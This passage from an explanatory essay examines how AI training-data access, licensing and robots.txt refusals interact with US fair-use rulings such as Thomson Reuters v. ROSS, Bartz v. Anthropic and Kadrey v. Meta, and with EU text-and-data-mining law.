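There is much less evidence about licences. Ben Popper, the host of Stack Overflow's podcast, said the company had agreed to let OpenAI and Google train on its data in return for resources. Longpre thought large sites and large AI companies could make such deals, while researchers, small publishers and individual artists could not.

Stack Overflow is an awkward example, though, because its users' posts carry an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues included posts from Stack Exchange, the network it belongs to, in their free corpus. Fan and colleagues removed stackexchange.com from theirs because its robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler. Whether a researcher may use such posts without paying depends on whether they follow the licence or the robots.txt file.

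Anyone can download Common Crawl's releases back to 2008, so older copies of web pages are a less exclusive advantage for large companies than they seem. Researchers give up those pages only if they choose to apply today's robots.txt files to them, as the Swiss teams did. Large companies have a clearer advantage in video, because most public video is on a few platforms, chiefly YouTube, which Google owns. A platform's terms can forbid outsiders to crawl even videos that their makers have openly licensed, as Longpre, Mahari, Lee and Lund told Mozilla.

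Mahari had originally opposed licensing for pretraining data because he thought only large companies could afford the fees. By the October 2024 podcast, he had changed his mind. Sites that earned nothing from licences were blocking crawlers anyway, so small companies and researchers were losing access with or without licensing. He now wanted creators to be able to state and enforce their preferences, hoping that fewer would then block everyone.

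### Whether research overrides a refusal

Even if researchers lose more, site owners may not owe them access. A novelist who has refused AI training can say that the refusal covers universities too. Longpre, Brannon and their co-authors report in the position paper that creators want "compensation, control, and credit", and an exemption for research would take away some of that control. It could also give companies access to the work, because anyone can download a corpus that researchers publish. Each of the three corpora in the audit had at least 100,000 downloads.

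Longpre and colleagues leave the matter open in the audit's ethics statement, writing that motives for restricting crawlers range from privacy to profit, and that some may not outweigh people's right to collect public material for study or non-commercial use. Longpre, Mahari, Lee and Lund were firmer in the Mozilla interview, where they said that archiving and academic research on the web deserve separate treatment because they bring clear benefits and do no economic harm. Their argument is persuasive in the case of a historian who reads archived pages, but less so for a university that trains a model and gives it away, because the model may compete with the writers whose work it was trained on.

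Asking every creator for permission would address the novelist's objection, but large companies could handle the paperwork most easily, which would give them an advantage. The position paper describes the same danger with an onerous provenance standard.

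## Copyright and fair use, from the first audit to the court rulings

In the United States, fair use largely determines whether the novelist's refusal has legal force. Copying her book to train a model infringes her copyright unless the copying is fair. The law firm Reed Smith summarizes the four factors courts weigh as the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is transformative if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. No single factor decides a case, but most of the argument over AI concerns purpose and market effect.

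### Missing and mistaken licences

The Data Provenance Initiative began its work on copyright with fine-tuning data. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Brannon co-wrote it and helped present it in his Mozilla talk. The team compared the licences it found with those listed on sites where developers download datasets, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong, often because they allowed more than the dataset's creators had. The team cut the share without a licence to about 30% by checking papers and original repositories.

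A careful developer could therefore break a licence without knowing it, for example by training a commercial model on data released only for non-commercial use. In their 2024 position paper, Longpre and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that developers often use fine-tuning datasets in ways the licences forbid. How much that matters under copyright law depends on whether the developer can rely on fair use, which requires no licence.

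### Text written for readers and text written for models

In the position paper, Longpre and colleagues think fair use may protect training on pretraining data, but probably does not protect copying a fine-tuning dataset written solely to train models.

The distinction rests on purpose and market effect. A newspaper article is written to inform readers, but a developer uses it to teach a program the patterns of language. A set of questions with example answers is written to train models, so a developer who copies it without permission is using it for its original purpose. Its creator also loses what may be the dataset's only kind of customer.

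The argument is strongest for a dataset that a company sells. It is weaker for one that academics give away, because they lose no sales, although they can still charge companies if they release it under a non-commercial licence. Many fine-tuning datasets also repackage exam questions, reviews or forum posts that people wrote for other reasons, and there the argument applies only to the added instructions and labels.

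Longpre and colleagues treat a model's outputs as a separate question from whether training is fair use. A developer could train lawfully on an article and still infringe its copyright if the model reproduces it almost word for word.

### What websites supply and what ChatGPT users ask for

The July 2024 audit provided data relevant to market effect. Longpre and colleagues suggested that if people rarely ask chatbots for what the source websites provide, chatbots may not be competing with many of those sites.

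To test this, they used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT. They sorted 100 conversations by hand to work out a set of categories, then had GPT-4o label another 1,000 chosen at random. They compared the results with the types of website among C4's 2,000 largest sources of text.

News sites supplied nearly 40% of those tokens, but fewer than 1% of the conversations seemed to be about news or current affairs. More than 30% were requests for creative writing, such as stories, poems and role-play, which few of the websites offered. Sexual role-play alone made up 12%, although the makers of all three corpora had tried to filter out sexual material. News sites were also the most likely to carry advertisements or a paywall, so the sites with the most obvious income to lose appeared to face little competition.

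Longpre and colleagues warned against treating this as a stronger case for fair use without further work. Brannon is not listed under the WildChat comparison, but the comparison draws on his work on website types.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The 40% figure covers only the largest sites. Across all of C4, news supplied 11.5% of tokens by the audit's estimate, and personal and organisational websites supplied about half. The mismatch with ChatGPT use remains but is much smaller.

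The conversations are a bigger problem. WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a page on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have been unusually technical or keen to test the chatbot's limits. The conversations ran from April 2023 to May 2024 and used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without live web search, so people had little reason to ask for the day's news.

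Later figures look very different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, classified about a million messages from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Fiction and role-play made up only about 2% of them, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. That category covers far more than news, but the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week.

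Even an accurate share would not measure harm. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, so 1% would be 180 million. Any loss to newspapers depends on whether people would otherwise have visited a news site, which WildChat cannot show. A user may also get reporting from a chatbot without asking for news. Longpre and colleagues note that an answer labelled "general information" could draw on newspaper articles.

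The comparison also leaves out books. Creative writing looks safe from competition partly because the audit examined only websites, but companies have also trained models on large collections of novels. If roughly 30% of requests were for stories and role-play, a novelist could cite the same data as evidence that chatbots compete with her.

### The first appeals court ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training, and it ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions that might answer it. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors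 place above each opinion.

In February 2025, a district court ruled that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, and the appeals court agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the material "for a highly similar purpose".

ROSS had argued that its users never saw the headnotes, only passages from public court opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that this argument failed because Westlaw and ROSS both ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made the copying "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million opinions that nobody owns. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court did not accept convenience as a justification.

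The ruling complicates the position paper's distinction. ROSS lost even though Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes for lawyers, not to train models. A text's original purpose is therefore only part of the test, because the court also considered what the finished product was for.

The ROSS case also had good evidence of market harm. ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. The WildChat comparison includes no evidence this direct, for or against the publishers.

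Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing that ROSS's system did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that ROSS competed with its source more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with theirs. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, nevertheless thinks the reasoning threatens those companies. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

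### Lost fees and a flood of new works

A chatbot can harm a publisher without taking its readers. The publisher might lose a licence fee that the developer would otherwise have paid, or the chatbot might help to fill the market with competing works. The 2024 comparison doesn't test either possibility, and US authorities disagree about both.

Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of generative models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. He compared the authors' worry about competing works to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more writers. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies.

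Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for a narrower reason. He thought a flood of machine-written books could seriously harm the market for human ones, especially ordinary genre fiction such as romances and spy novels. The authors lost because they offered no real evidence that this was happening. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depend on the facts before the judges, so neither settles the question for other developers.

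The US Copyright Office had already sided with the authors on market harm in a pre-publication report that May, though its views do not bind the courts. The office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that both lost licensing income and competition from AI-generated works could count against a developer.

| | Was the training fair? | Do lost licence fees count? | Does a flood of competing works count? |
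|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | No | Yes, in the district court | Not at issue |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes | No | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Yes, on the evidence offered | No | Yes, with evidence |
| Copyright Office | Depends on the use | Yes, where a market exists or is likely | Yes |

The dispute over fees is partly circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if the developer had to pay one, which is what the court is trying to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such losses for this reason. The law firm FKKS reports that the district judge in the ROSS case did count them, because the copying threatened Thomson Reuters's opportunities to license its data.

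Both sides are now arguing the point in New York, where the *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI. Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the publishers, argues that a robust market for training licences already exists. Sag (2026), in an amicus brief, answers that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that companies may buy licences to gain access or avoid lawsuits. He also considers internet-scale licensing impossible.

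An older case, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), gives the publishers some help. The appeals court whose decisions bind the New York judge counted lost fees for photocopying journal articles as market harm, partly because publishers had a workable system for selling permission. As AI companies buy more licences, news articles become easier to compare with those journals. Sag's objection is still persuasive for the millions of small sites that no company has offered to pay.

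The case also tests the 2024 argument more directly than the disputes over books do, because it concerns news. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the judge, Sidney Stein, had not ruled by 2 November 2026 on whether to decide it without a trial. The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks the training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. WildChat could not have captured harm from the second practice, since the models in it did not fetch pages.

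A dispute over song lyrics is also unsettled. On 21 October, a federal judge in California appeared open to Anthropic's fair-use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### The force of a refusal in US law

If training is fair use, copyright law does not require a developer to get permission, and a site owner who wants to refuse has to rely on other law, mainly the rules on access controls and contracts.

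Ziff Davis, which publishes *PCMag* and *Mashable*, argued that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring robots.txt. The Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Judge Stein rejected the claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. A login page or a network-level block can keep a crawler out, so a site that uses one probably has a better claim against a crawler that gets around it.

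Longpre and colleagues, who conducted the audit, had reached a similar view of robots.txt in 2024. They describe it as a legally unenforceable guideline, and terms of service as a legal agreement between a site and its users. They add that a robots.txt file may have no plausible means of enforcement unless terms of service support it.

Terms of service offer uncertain protection against crawling. A contract needs agreement, and a crawler can read public pages without clicking to accept any terms. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to regulate what copyright law already governs. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup dismissed claims that a data-collection company had broken X's terms by copying public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system without exceptions such as fair use. Terms restricting crawling covered about 45%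 of C4's tokens, but nobody knows how many of those terms a court would enforce.

A refusal may matter somewhat in the fair-use analysis itself. ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw with borrowed credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. Brinsa notes that the appeals court said this counted against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters. Sag accepts that lawful access may sometimes be relevant to market harm. But fetching a public page that robots.txt disallows is much milder than using someone else's password, and a court might give it no weight.

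### The European opt-out

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that right. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

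Whether a refusal counts can therefore depend on its form. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI research. The agency website that displayed the picture forbade automated copying in its written terms. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because software could not reliably read such terms when LAION made the copy in 2021. Many of the refusals that the audit found only in terms of service could fail for the same reason, at least for copies made at that time, so the case for better machine-readable signals is stronger in Europe than in the United States, where even a perfect signal may have no legal force.

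The directive also treats research separately, much as some of the audit's authors wanted. Under Article 3, universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright holders cannot opt out. A European university could therefore train a research model on the history society's pages even if the society had refused AI training. A company that later used the university's corpus commercially would have to respect the refusal.

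The right to refuse belongs to the copyright holder, though, so it is unclear whether a forum operator can use robots.txt to reserve rights in posts that belong to its users.
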